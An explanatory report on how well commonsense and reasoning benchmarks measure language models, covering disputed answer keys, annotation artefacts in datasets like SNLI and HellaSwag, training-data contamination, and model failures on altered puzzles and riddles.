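The 85% has more than one possible explanation. Stating the task may have led the model to work out that the car had to be there. It may also have made clear that the question was about washing a car, not about effort. But the original question already included the goal, so a model that needs to restate it before taking it into account has made a mistake under either explanation.

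Some commenters thought a model should ask the user what they meant. IBM researchers Chris Hay and Marina Danilevsky both replied that constant questions would annoy people. A model could instead cover both possibilities in one sentence by recommending driving unless the car is already at the car wash.

### How much common sense varies

People can also disagree with an answer key because they hold different beliefs. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025) analysed 2,046 people's ratings of 4,407 short statements. Each person rated 50 statements, saying whether they agreed and whether they thought most other people would. Of those who rated "An accountant is good at mathematics and logic", 89% agreed. Only 12 of 21 people agreed that "Eighty percent of success is showing up".

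Nguyen and colleagues use these ratings to score common sense without an answer key. A person's consensus score is how often their judgement matches the majority's, and their awareness score is how often they correctly predict what the majority thinks. The overall score is the square root of the product of the two. Someone with a consensus score of 81% and an awareness score of 64% would score 72% overall.

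By this measure, 25 of the 35 models that Nguyen and colleagues tested scored below the median person. The best, Mixtral-8x22B, scored higher than 64.5% of people. Many of these models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, are now old, so the ranking is weak evidence about the systems of late 2026. The spread among people is the more lasting result, and because of it Nguyen and colleagues rejected a single level of "human performance" and instead reported where each model would fall among people.

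They also cite audits of commonsense benchmarks in which new annotators contradicted up to a quarter of the official answers. On a benchmark with that many disputed answers, someone who always agreed with the new annotators would score 75%. A model that scored 95% would be good at matching the official answers, but might not share most people's common sense. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) make a similar criticism in *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines*, after testing people on ten AI benchmarks. They object to answer keys that nobody has validated with human participants and to benchmarks that ignore how much people's answers vary.

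This is a particular problem for tests whose answers come from one author. Philip had specialists with PhDs in several fields check SimpleBench's questions. That should catch outright errors, but specialists may not answer as ordinary adults do. Tang's answers have been checked less, which matters most for the three questions where no model ever gave his answer.

Differences in people's beliefs are less of a problem for physical questions than for social ones. Whether success depends on showing up is partly a matter of opinion, and people from different backgrounds may reasonably disagree about whether a remark is sarcastic or a hint. But a car has to be at the car wash to be washed there, whatever a person's background. Differences in belief therefore cast more doubt on BrainBench's "pragmatic/social intent" category than on its presence-constraint questions. If adults disagree about the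 presence-constraint questions, the more likely causes are haste or a different interpretation of the situation.

### Are human and model mistakes alike?

The majority can also be wrong. In a well-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Many people say 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents, which makes the bat $1.05 and the total $1.10.

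For *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (2005), the psychologist Shane Frederick gave this problem and two others like it to 3,428 people, mostly students. A third got all three wrong, and only 17% got all three right. The mistake on the bat-and-ball problem resembles the models' mistake on the car wash question. In both, a quick answer comes to mind from the numbers, and a person who accepts it without checking misses the condition that rules it out. That condition is explicit in the bat-and-ball problem, but the need to have the car at the car wash is unstated.

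People and models miss different questions, though. Many people miss another of Frederick's problems, about lily pads that double in area every day, but the models in BrainBench did far better on questions about exponential growth than on those about presence constraints. Most people get the car wash question right, while most of the models Wunderlich tested got it wrong. A model's failure on a question people find easy is therefore weak evidence of how it will do on questions people find hard.

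Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues compared the two kinds of mistake more systematically in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024). A content effect occurs when an argument's subject matter influences judgements about its logic. For example, people often accept the argument that all flowers need water, roses need water, and therefore roses are flowers. The conclusion is true but does not follow from the premises, as replacing "roses" with "dogs" shows.

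Lampinen and colleagues gave people and models three kinds of logic problem. Both groups did better when prior knowledge supported the right answer. But in one task, deciding which cards must be turned over to check a rule, people did much worse than the large models and made different mistakes.

These results undermine the argument that a model cannot be reasoning if it relies on familiar associations, because people rely on them too. They do not show that the car wash failure is the kind of mistake people make. In a content effect, knowledge of the world interferes with logic, whereas the right answer to the car wash question comes from such knowledge. The model fails because it gives too much weight to a different piece of knowledge, that short trips are good for walking.

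We can also compare mistakes by whether people correct them when someone points them out. Andrew Meyer and Shane Frederick ran 59 studies with more than 72,000 participants, mainly on the bat-and-ball problem, for *The formation and revision of intuitions* (2023). Many people kept their wrong answer even when shown simple arithmetic that contradicted it. The car wash question should be easier to correct, since a reminder that the car is at home leaves nothing to calculate. But Rapidata's participants answered only once, so their results cannot confirm this.

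There is more evidence about models. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) asked models for help with plans that cannot work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and included numbers that invite calculation. Sometimes a model noticed the problem but helped with the plan anyway. Wu and colleagues collected these replies from four models and queried the models again. Each model corrected more than 90% of its failures when told the problem or when asked about the relevant fact on its own. Only two of the four did so when given a milder hint to consider whether the plan was feasible.

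These models were likely to do well because they had already detected the problem once. Wu and colleagues also tested no people, so their results can't show whether people would correct themselves more often.

In an example from IBM, Phil Nguyen, who makes comic videos about chatbots, asked several of them how to drink from a cup with a sealed top and an open bottom. The cup was upside down, but the chatbots said that drinking from it was impossible. ChatGPT gave the same answer when shown a photo of the cup. When Nguyen turned the cup the right way up on camera, ChatGPT said it must be reversible. Few adults would need that much help, but a comedian has good reason to publish the worst exchange he gets, so this one may not be typical.

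A correction also tends to last longer with a person than with a model. A person who has fallen for the car wash question once will probably recognise it the next time. A model can use a correction for the rest of a conversation because it is part of the text the model is working from. But as Danilevsky explains, the correction does not change the model itself, because that requires further training. Unless the chat service stores the correction, the next conversation starts without it, and the model can make the same mistake again.

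## Can a model pass a commonsense benchmark without common sense?

If a model could reach a near-human score on HellaSwag or CommonsenseQA without common sense, its failure on the car wash question would be unsurprising. One way to reach such a score is to use artefacts, which are accidental clues to the answer. Researchers showed in 2018 and 2019 that the models of the time relied heavily on artefacts. The evidence that current models do so is weaker. On HellaSwag, artefacts could explain at most about two-thirds of one large model's margin over guessing, and that model clearly used the question as well.

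### How a test item gives away its answer

The best-documented artefacts come from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. To build the SNLI dataset, researchers showed crowd workers a photo caption and asked them to write three sentences about it: one that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Each test item pairs a caption with one of these sentences, and the model has to say which kind of sentence it is.

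Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, give an example in which the caption describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. A worker wrote these sentences:

- "There are at least three people on a loading dock." (true)
- "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family." (possible)
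- "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." (false)

To label the true sentence as intended, a reader adds one woman to two men and notices that they are all on the dock. But a reader who has never seen the caption can guess all three labels from the shortcuts people take when writing in a hurry. They can make the caption vaguer to get a true sentence, using phrases like "at least", add a motive to get one that might be true, or insert "not" to get a false one.

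Workers' other habits also left clues to whether a sentence was true or false. To write a true sentence, they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal" or "guitar" with "instrument". To write a false one, they often described someone as sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. Some of these habits may have come from the instructions, where the sample item turned two dogs running through a field into "animals outdoors". Both "animals" and "outdoors" became signs of a true sentence.

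A program can learn such habits by counting. Gururangan and colleagues measured the link between a word and a label by their pointwise mutual information:

log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

The value is zero when a word is no more common under that label than overall, and positive when it is more common. Suppose "sleeping" appears in 300 sentences, 240 of them false, and a third of all sentences are false. The fraction is then 0.8 divided by 0.333, or 2.4. A program that answers "false" whenever it sees "sleeping" is right on 80% of those sentences without reading a caption.

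A classifier can combine thousands of weak clues, even though no single word appears often enough to reveal most of the answers. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the workers' sentences without the captions, using only which words and pairs of words occurred. It labelled 67% of SNLI's test sentences correctly, whereas always choosing the most common label would have scored 34%. On MultiNLI, a later collection with more varied texts, it scored about 53%, compared with 35% for always choosing the most common label.

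### Early demonstrations

These older experiments used models far smaller than today's. Developers trained the models separately for each test on thousands of its own items, which gave the models ample opportunity to learn clues specific to that test.

Gururangan and colleagues tested whether stronger models used the same clues by dividing SNLI's test items into "easy" ones, which their caption-blind classifier had got right, and "hard" ones, which it had got wrong. The best of three models scored 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. They concluded that such models rely heavily on artefacts, and the gap supports this. But the model's score on the hard items was still about twice what guessing would achieve, even though the classifier's clues pointed to the wrong label, so it must have got something from comparing the two sentences.

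Niven and Kao (2019) reported a more extreme case in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*. They tested BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, on items that each contain a claim, a reason and two possible assumptions, only one of which makes the reason support the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right assumption is that other search engines do not redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

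BERT's best run scored 77%, three points below people with no training in the task. However, the right assumption in the Google item contains "not" and the wrong one doesn't. In 64% of items, "not" appeared in only one of the two assumptions, and that assumption was right 61% of the time. Someone who always picked it and guessed on the other items would score 57%. BERT evidently combined many such clues, because it scored 71% when Niven and Kao gave it only the two assumptions, without the argument.

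They then balanced the test by adding a mirror image of each item. If the claim becomes "Google is a harmful monopoly", the right assumption is that other search engines all redirect to Google. Each assumption is right in one version and wrong in the other, so its wording no longer helps identify the right answer. BERT's best score fell to 53% and its average to 50%, the same as guessing. Niven and Kao concluded that BERT had learned nothing about understanding arguments, and the evidence supports this for a model trained on 1,210 items.

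A shortcut can also depend on sentence structure. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models trained on MultiNLI assumed one sentence must follow from another if all its words appeared in the other. This rule correctly predicts that "The actor paid the judge" follows from "The judge was paid by the actor", but wrongly predicts that it follows from "The actor was paid by the judge". In MultiNLI's training data, 2,158 items fitted the rule and 261 contradicted it, so a model that learned the rule would be right on 89% of those items.

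McCoy and colleagues also tested two narrower versions of the rule. One applies when the second sentence is an unbroken run of words from the first, so a model following it would infer "The actor danced" from "The doctor near the actor danced". The other applies when the second sentence is a complete clause within the first, so a model following it would infer "The artist slept" from "If the artist slept, the actor ran".

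They wrote 30,000 new items, half of which broke the rules. Four models that did well on the standard test mostly scored under 10% on the rule-breaking items. Random guessing would have scored about 50%, so the models were consistently applying a wrong rule. Adding similar items to the training data reduced the problem, which suggests that the original data had done little to steer the models toward a better rule.

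### Filtering out the clues

By then the same problem had appeared in a test of common sense. In SWAG, the predecessor of HellaSwag, the answerer had to choose which of four endings came next after a video caption. BERT scored 86.7%, close to the human score of 88%. When Zellers and colleagues removed the caption, BERT still scored 74.8%. When they also scrambled the words within each ending, it scored 60.4%, far above the 25% expected from guessing. BERT had learned to recognise the style of the language model that wrote SWAG's wrong endings.

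HellaSwag was meant to fix this through adversarial filtering, which uses a classifier to find wrong answers that are hard to detect:

1. A language model writes many wrong endings for each description.
2. The researchers divide the items at random into two parts and train a classifier on one part to tell human endings from machine endings.
3. In the other part, they replace the machine endings that the classifier spots easily.
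4. They repeat this with new random divisions until the classifier's accuracy stops falling.
5. People read the results and reject any machine endings that seem realistic.

SWAG used the same procedure, but with a weaker text generator and weaker classifiers. When Zellers and colleagues repeated the procedure with BERT as the classifier, BERT's accuracy never fell below about 75% with SWAG's generator, because too many of the generated endings looked machine-made. With OpenAI's first GPT model as the generator, BERT's accuracy on video captions fell below 30%.

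The procedure removes only the clues that the classifier can find. BERT scored just 47.3% on the finished benchmark partly because the makers had kept wrong endings that BERT failed to spot. Later models process text far better than BERT and may detect oddities it missed in these endings, which a 2018 model wrote. Even BERT could detect some of them. On the two-sentence endings taken from how-to articles, its accuracy was still about 40% when filtering stopped, well above guessing, because longer passages give the model writing them more chances to make a detectable mistake.

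Epoch AI's description of HellaSwag as resistant "by construction" to shallow shortcuts is fair for the earlier models that exploited them, but the construction can't guarantee the same resistance against later models. Zellers and colleagues, who created HellaSwag, expected this and argued that benchmarks would have to be rebuilt as models improved.

WinoGrande adapted the method to sentences written by people, deleting whole items instead of replacing wrong answers. It used a language model to turn each item into a list of numbers, trained many simple classifiers on those numbers, and dropped the items whose answers the classifiers predicted too easily.

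Gururangan and colleagues had already pointed out that deleting items can create new clues. If researchers delete every false sentence containing "no", the word will then appear mostly in true and possible sentences. Deletion can also remove easy items that test real knowledge, such as that a dog is an animal. Gururangan and colleagues suggested balancing the clues across the labels instead, as Niven and Kao later did.

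### How the Winograd schema challenge fell

Winograd schemas had this kind of balance from the start, because changing one word reverses the answer. Yet programs went from roughly chance to human level within about three years. As Kocijan and colleagues recount, a system scored 72.5% on a standard set of 273 sentences in May 2019, and WinoGrande reported 90.1% that November. The successful systems were large language models that had learned from huge amounts of text, and developers often trained them further on similar pronoun problems.

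Some Winograd schemas contain a clue in the changed word. In one, a tree crashes through the roof of a house, and the owner has to get "it" repaired or removed. People often talk about repairing roofs and seldom about repairing trees, so word association is enough to work out what "it" refers to. Trichelair and colleagues (2018), in *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks*, identified 37 such sentences, or 13.6% of the set.

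These sentences explain little of the 90.1% accuracy, which amounts to 246 correct answers. Even if the system got all 37 easy sentences right, it must also have got 209 of the other 236 right, or 88.6%.

Yanai Elazar and colleagues proposed two further explanations in 2021, which Kocijan and colleagues discuss: lax scoring, and leakage of knowledge and reasoning from the training text, a problem related to contamination. Scores dropped significantly when Elazar's team corrected for these and for the remaining artefacts. Their study concentrated on models trained on labelled examples, so it is weaker evidence about later models that did well without such training.

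The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter correctly predicted in a 2011 email to Davis, one of the challenge's creators, that the contest would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" that solved the puzzles without solving the problem of understanding. Kocijan and colleagues, including Davis, now accept that they were wrong to assume a program would need common sense for the task just because people use common sense to do it. A model trained on pronoun problems might use the fact that small things fit in large containers to work out what "it" refers to, but be unable to use the same fact to plan how to pack a suitcase.

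A model might pass a commonsense benchmark without common sense, and a high score on pronoun problems can't rule that out. But this possibility doesn't show that the systems relied on superficial clues, and the 88.6% figure is evidence against simple word association as the main explanation.

### What models can do with only the endings

HellaSwag, published in 2019, remained in wide use. Chizhov, Nee and colleagues (2025), in *What the HellaSwag?*, audited the 10,042 questions in its validation set, which many developers use as the test. They removed the description from each question and asked models to choose among the endings. On average, 68% of the models' choices stayed the same, and the results were similar when the filler text "Lorem ipsum dolor" replaced the description. They concluded that the benchmark does not accurately measure commonsense reasoning.

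The 68% figure is weaker evidence than it sounds. Qwen 2.5, a model with 32 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers), picked the right ending 92% of the time with the description and 70% without it. If success in the two conditions were independent, the model would still be right both times on 64% of the questions (0.92 × 0.70), close to the actual 67%. Most of the overlap therefore follows from the two scores and doesn't show that the model ignored the description.

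A better check is to take the questions a model got wrong when given only the endings and count how many it got right when also given the description. Chizhov and colleagues published the results needed for this calculation.

| Model and scoring method | Score with description | Score with endings only | Right with description, among those missed without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters, by probability | 62% | 47% | 37% |
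| OLMo 2, 32 billion, by probability | 87% | 65% | 68% |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion, asked to choose | 86% | 50% | 82% |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion, asked to choose | 92% | 70% | 83% |

"By probability" means that the researchers took the ending to which the model gave the highest probability as its answer. The description helped the small model little. With it, the model got only 37% of the questions it had missed without it right, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The two larger models correctly answered more than four-fifths of the questions they had missed when they could compare all the endings. Evidently, a model that can answer many questions from the endings alone still uses the rest of the question when it is available.

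A correct answer given without the start of the passage can come from common sense rather than an artefact. For example, one of HellaSwag's wrong endings advises drivers to stop at a red light for no more than two seconds. Anyone who knows about traffic lights can reject that ending without reading what comes before it.

Other results do point to artefacts. The 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored 72% when the right ending was the longest and 59% when a wrong one was. Chizhov and colleagues also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet check every question for errors. It judged all four endings implausible in 4.1% of questions, yet Qwen 2.5 chose the official answer to 83% of these. If Claude was right about them, Qwen must have picked the official answers using some clue other than common sense.

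### Errors that lower scores

The same audit found faults that can lower a model's score. Claude rated the official answer as wrong in 3.7% of questions, and in 21.1% it rated another ending as equally good. Chizhov and colleagues had told Claude which answer was official, which may have biased its ratings toward that answer.

If these rates are right, even a perfect reasoner would score only about 86%. It would lose 3.7 points to errors in the answer key and, if it chose at random between two equally good endings, about half of the 21.1 points for questions that have them. But Qwen 2.5 scored 92%, and the human baseline is 95.6%. Perhaps Claude judged too many endings to be equally good, or perhaps people and models can both tell which ending a human wrote, in which case the highest HellaSwag scores partly measure sensitivity to writing style.

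To reduce these problems, Chizhov and colleagues released GoldenSwag, a cleaned set of 1,525 questions, about 15% of the original. They removed ungrammatical and ambiguous questions, questions whose endings differed greatly in length, and any question that at least seven of ten models had answered from the endings alone. Small models scored lower on the cleaned set than on HellaSwag, while the larger ones scored higher.

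We would expect that split if artefacts had helped the small models more and errors had lowered the large models' scores. The small models also scored below chance when they saw only the endings, but this is weaker evidence because the researchers had used some of the same models to decide which questions to remove.

### Easy and hard questions in one score

A benchmark score can also mislead because it averages questions of very different difficulty. *Beyond Surface Simplicity* (Lian, Sun and colleagues, 2025) points to a CommonsenseQA item that asks where all animals live. The options are the moon, fairgrounds, the surface of the earth, a meadow and zoos. Some animals live in meadows and zoos, so the answerer must notice the word "all" to rule those places out, even though the benchmark is supposed to test knowledge more than reasoning.

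To measure this hidden difficulty, they had Llama 3.1 8B write several chains of reasoning for each question. Of the chains that reached the official answer, they kept the one that used the fewest facts and counted how many of those facts the question had not supplied. They then compared the third of the questions with the lowest counts to the third with the highest.

On CommonsenseQA, Llama 3.1 8B scored 84.1% on the easy third and 59.3% on the hard third when it answered without writing out its reasoning, a gap of 24.8 percentage points and the largest in the study. Llama also produced the difficulty ratings, so the gap could partly reflect weaknesses specific to that model. But Gemma 2 9B, a Google model that played no part in the ratings, showed a gap of 19.6 points on the same questions. Some questions may also be rated hard because their official answers are doubtful and take a long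 argument to reach.

Further training on commonsense questions cut Llama's gap to 12.7 points, mostly by raising its score on the hard third to 75.4%. The scores can't show whether the model learned to reason better or learned the benchmark's clues. Lian and colleagues tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the size of the gap in today's leading models is unknown.

### How much of a high score artefacts can explain

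The HellaSwag results put an upper limit on how much artefacts could contribute to the audited models' scores. Guessing would score 25%, so Qwen 2.5's 92% is 67 points above chance. It could get 45 of those points, or about two-thirds, from the endings alone. OLMo 2, when asked to choose, could get 25 of its 61 points above chance this way, or about 40%. The true contribution of artefacts is probably smaller, because common sense is enough to rule out some absurd endings, and the larger models could often answer from the description when the endings misled them.

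These limits may not hold for the leading models of late 2026, which are probably better at spotting machine-written endings and would then score higher without the description. They also don't apply to other benchmarks, whose wrong answers came from different sources. In CommonsenseQA and PIQA, for instance, people wrote wrong options, so any clues would come from the writers' habits.

A model can't use artefacts in answer options when a question has no options. Many prompts in Humanity's First Exam have none, so such artefacts can't be the main reason for the leading models' high scores on it. But few of the exam's prompts test common sense, so those scores are weak evidence about whether the models have it.

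## How much do models answer from text they have seen before?

A model that picks the right ending on HellaSwag may have inferred it from the description, or it may have trained on the passage. The right endings are real sentences from video captions and how-to articles, and the benchmark has been public since 2019. Unlike artefacts, contamination helps only models that trained on the test or close copies of it.

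Memory can also cause mistakes when a question looks like a famous puzzle but differs in one important detail, because the usual answer is then wrong. Researchers found little sign that contamination raised leading models' scores on a well-known arithmetic test. But in 2026, altering riddles still lowered the scores of nine models by 34 percentage points when the models ran without a reasoning mode.

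### How researchers detect contamination

The most direct way to check whether a model has seen a test before is to search its training data for long runs of words from the test. This requires access to the data, which most companies keep private, and it misses paraphrases and translations. Outsiders usually have to infer from what a model writes whether the test was in its training data.

Researchers can test whether a model has seen a test item before by giving it the start of the item and asking it to continue word for word. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the first 40% of each of 30 popular riddles. The models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly, which would be very unlikely if they had not seen them before.

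Another way to detect text a model has seen before is the Data Contamination Quiz, in which the model must pick out an original item from copies with a few words changed. *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?* (2026) applied the quiz to online posts containing queer slang. It put contamination at 57% to 62% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, between about 11% and 17% for two Llama models, and zero for Qwen3-32B, so public text that one model has seen can be new to another. However, the slang test asked for definitions, and a model can memorise a sentence without being able to define the slang in it.

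Neither method shows how many points memory adds to a score. To measure that, researchers can write a new test that matches the old one in style and difficulty, and check whether scores fall. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) did this for GSM8k, a set of arithmetic word problems. Accuracy on the new test, GSM1k, was up to 8% lower. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8k's text tended to lose more, as you would expect if they had seen that text before. The leading models of the time lost little or nothing, and even the worst affected model families still solved many problems they had not seen.

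Mirzadeh and colleagues used a less laborious method the same year in *GSM-Symbolic*, turning GSM8k problems into templates. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) reports that common models did worse when the numbers changed and when the problems included irrelevant information. Only the drop from changed numbers is relevant to whether models answer from memory, because irrelevant information makes a problem harder for anyone. *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and even the small Llama 3 8B handled the changed problems well.

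Writing a new version of equal difficulty is harder for a commonsense benchmark than for an arithmetic one. A program can change the numbers in an arithmetic problem and recompute the answer, but a new version of the question about where one would not want a fox needs a new situation, new wrong answers and people to confirm that it is equally easy. The effect of contamination on HellaSwag or CommonsenseQA is therefore less certain. If contamination raised scores by 8 points, its largest effect on GSM8k, a HellaSwag score of 95% would fall to 87% without it, still far above the 25% expected from guessing.

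### Keeping the questions secret

An unpublished test is much less likely to be in the training data, so Google keeps most of Humanity's First Exam private. NIST, the US standards agency, takes a similar approach in its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* programme, where developers can volunteer their models for testing on unseen data in a closed environment.

Test questions are hard to keep secret when the tester and the developer are different organisations. A tester who uses a company's normal service has to send the questions to the company's servers and trust the company not to keep them. Alternatively, the company can give the tester the model's weights, the numbers produced by training, but it then risks losing valuable property.

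In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a pilot that avoids both risks. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes running the model and the test together inside an enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents stay hidden even from its operator. Cryptographic checks let each side verify that its material, Google's model weights or the tester's prompts, stays hidden from the other.

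OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes an evaluation of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in which Google saw neither the prompts nor the responses. AVERI, an outside evaluator, tested the model with unreleased prompts from the benchmarking group MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own. OpenMined, a non-profit, wrote the software that each party used to submit its material and approve what would run.

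Neither announcement gives scores, so the pilot shows that such a test is feasible but not how much contamination had raised earlier results. Even a secret question could closely resemble one that the model saw in training.

### When a famous puzzle changes

In the Monty Hall problem, a game-show contestant chooses one of three doors, one of which hides a prize. The host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with no prize behind it and offers to let the contestant switch to the remaining door. The first choice was right with probability 1/3, and opening a losing door doesn't change that, so the contestant should switch to the remaining door, which has the prize with probability 2/3.

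Williams and Huckle (2024), in *Easy Problems That LLMs Get Wrong*, changed the Monty Hall problem so that the host opens no door. The contestant picks door 1, and the host asks, "Do you want to pick door No.2 instead?" The contestant has learned nothing about where the prize is, so each door still has a 1/3 chance and switching makes no difference. Claude 3 Opus identified this as the classic Monty Hall problem and answered that it is always better to switch.

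This was one of 30 questions that Williams and Huckle put to seven models. Some of the questions were altered puzzles, and others were about counting, directions or language. The best model, GPT-4 Turbo, scored 38%, although it scored 95.3% on HellaSwag. Fourteen people averaged 86% on Williams and Huckle's questions. The gap is partly due to selection, because Williams and Huckle included a question only if at least one model got it wrong.

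Models made similar mistakes on river-crossing puzzles. In the classic puzzle, a farmer has to take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river one at a time without leaving the wolf alone with the goat or the goat alone with the cabbage. The Decoder's *LLMs give ridiculous answers to a simple river crossing puzzle* describes a version in which the farmer doesn't need to cross at all, but GPT-4o proposed nine crossings.

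Models can still fail well-known puzzles, however. In *LLM+AL* (2025), GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.0 Ultra all solved a classic river crossing puzzle but failed a variant with a shorter solution. They also failed the original missionaries-and-cannibals puzzle, which is also a classic but takes 11 steps, compared with 7 for the first puzzle. Only o1-preview, which has a reasoning mode, solved all three without help from other software.

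Malek and colleagues studied the effect more systematically by making 97 well-known puzzles trivial with small edits. In one original, 100 people walk past 100 closed lockers. The first opens every locker, the second closes every second one, the third changes every third one, and so on, which leaves 10 open at the end. In the easy version, only the first two people walk past, so 50 lockers stay open, but Gemini answered 10 for both versions.

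All ten models did worse on the easy puzzles than on the originals. GPT-4o fell from 75.3% to 19.6%, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 93.8% to 62.9%, and o3 from 87.6% to 74.2%, the smallest drop. For 22 of the 97 easy puzzles, the reasoning model o1 gave a wrong answer that almost exactly repeated the solution to the original.

A model might fail an easy puzzle because it can't do the reasoning, or because its wording resembles the original puzzle's. To separate these causes, Malek and colleagues rewrote 64 of the easy puzzles, changing the setting but keeping the logic. For example, chameleons that change colour when they meet became football fans who change teams.

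| Model | Famous puzzle | Easy version | Easy version, reworded | Share of errors removed by rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% | 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67% | 55% | 63% | 18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% | 24% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% | 18% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% | 18% |
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% | 20% |

The last column compares the two error rates. For instance, o1 got 50% of the easy puzzles wrong in their familiar wording and 41% after rewording. Rewording therefore lowered the error rate by 9 points, or 18%, leaving most of the errors.

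The selection of puzzles probably widened the gap between the two easy versions. Malek and colleagues told the people simplifying the puzzles to keep trying until large models gave the original puzzle's solution. They kept a reworded version only if the model that wrote it could also solve it. On the other hand, a model may recognise the chameleon puzzle even when it is about football fans, so rewording may not fully remove the influence of memory. These results support memory as one cause of the mistakes, but we can't tell from them exactly how many it causes.

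### A retest with riddles in 2026

Fascendini and colleagues ran a similar test on newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all without a reasoning mode. They removed the trick from each of 30 riddles. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The usual explanation is that Sunday is the name of his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, which fits a one-night stay without any trick.

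| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| 100 people | 50.5% | 80.5% |

The models gave a non-literal answer to about half of the altered riddles, while people did so 12% of the time. Every model did worse on the altered riddles, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's performance dropped the least, and it usually switched to a literal answer.

The comparison on the original riddles slightly favours the models, because Fascendini and colleagues excluded eight human answers where the person already knew the riddle but made no such exclusion for the models. The altered riddles are a fairer comparison, though some are odd. Asking "How is this possible?" about an ordinary overnight stay suggests a trick, which may explain some of the people's mistakes as well.

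The test also provides evidence that memorisation helps models solve original riddles but hurts them on altered ones. A one-unit increase in the researchers' measure of memorisation was associated with 43% higher odds of solving the original riddle and 24% lower odds of solving the altered one. For a model with a 51% chance of solving an altered riddle, that decrease would lower the chance to about 44%. The effect is moderate and only a correlation. The best-known riddles may also be the ones whose altered versions sound strangest, which could explain some of the decrease.

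Models show a similar weakness on psychological tests. In their survey, Song and colleagues describe tests of whether a model can work out what someone else believes, such as what a person expects to find in a mislabeled, unopened container. Newer models, including GPT-4o and o1-mini, solve many of the standard versions, but small changes to the tests can still make them fail.

### How many sisters does Alice's brother have?

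Altered puzzles contain a trap, so a low score on them may mean only that the trap works. Nezhurina and colleagues used a plainer question: if Alice has N brothers and M sisters, how many sisters does each brother have? If all the siblings share the same parents, each brother's sisters are Alice and her M sisters, so the answer is M + 1.

Changing N and M doesn't change the reasoning, so a model that understands the question should do about equally well with any small numbers. But in 60 trials for each of four pairs of numbers, GPT-4 was almost always right with one pair and almost always wrong with another. Its average was 48%. If its chance of answering correctly had been 48% for every pair, each pair's score would nearly always have fallen between 35% and 61%.

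GPT-4o averaged 59% and Claude 3 Opus 51%, with similar swings. Most other models scored below 40%. Asking the models to think step by step didn't remove the swings.

Nezhurina and colleagues then checked whether the models could handle each part of the problem. They kept the same description of the family and asked how many brothers Alice's sister has (N), how many siblings Alice has (N + M), or how many girls there are in total (M + 1). The models did well on all three, and the swings mostly disappeared. The models could count Alice among the girls, but didn't reliably do so when the question was about her brother.

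Reasoning models did better, but the accuracy of many still swung widely between versions of the problem. To reduce the chance that the models had seen the problem before, Nezhurina and colleagues gave them newer versions, including one about male and female friends instead of siblings. DeepSeek R1 averaged 59% on the friends version but scored 97% on a benchmark of competition mathematics. A smaller model trained on R1's reasoning scored 0.3% on the friends version and 94% on the competition problems. Across the newer versions, the largest models without a reasoning mode scored under 20%, while o1-preview and o3-mini scored above 70% with only small swings. They could not rule out that those two had seen the problems in training, because OpenAI does not publish its training data.

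These models are old by the standards of late 2026. Humanity's First Exam tests the same kind of stability with families of reworded prompts, and GPT-6.2 Astra answered every prompt correctly in more than 90% of the families. Swings as large as GPT-4's must now be uncommon in the best models, at least on that exam's tasks.

### When the right answer is an unlikely one

The Alice question wasn't a famous puzzle when GPT-4 failed it, so the model had no well-known solution to repeat. R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues proposed a broader explanation for such failures in *Embers of autoregression* (2024). As Malek and colleagues summarise it, a model's accuracy depends heavily on how likely the task, the input and the correct output are to appear in its training data.

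Models tend to answer from text they have seen before because training rewards them for predicting text. Suppose that 999 out of 1,000 texts about a game show with three doors contain the standard Monty Hall problem and end with advice to switch. A new text leaves out the part where the host opens a door. Even if that omission is 50 times as common in texts with a different answer, the odds still favour "switch" by about 20 to 1. "Switch" is a good prediction for such texts in general but the wrong answer to this question.

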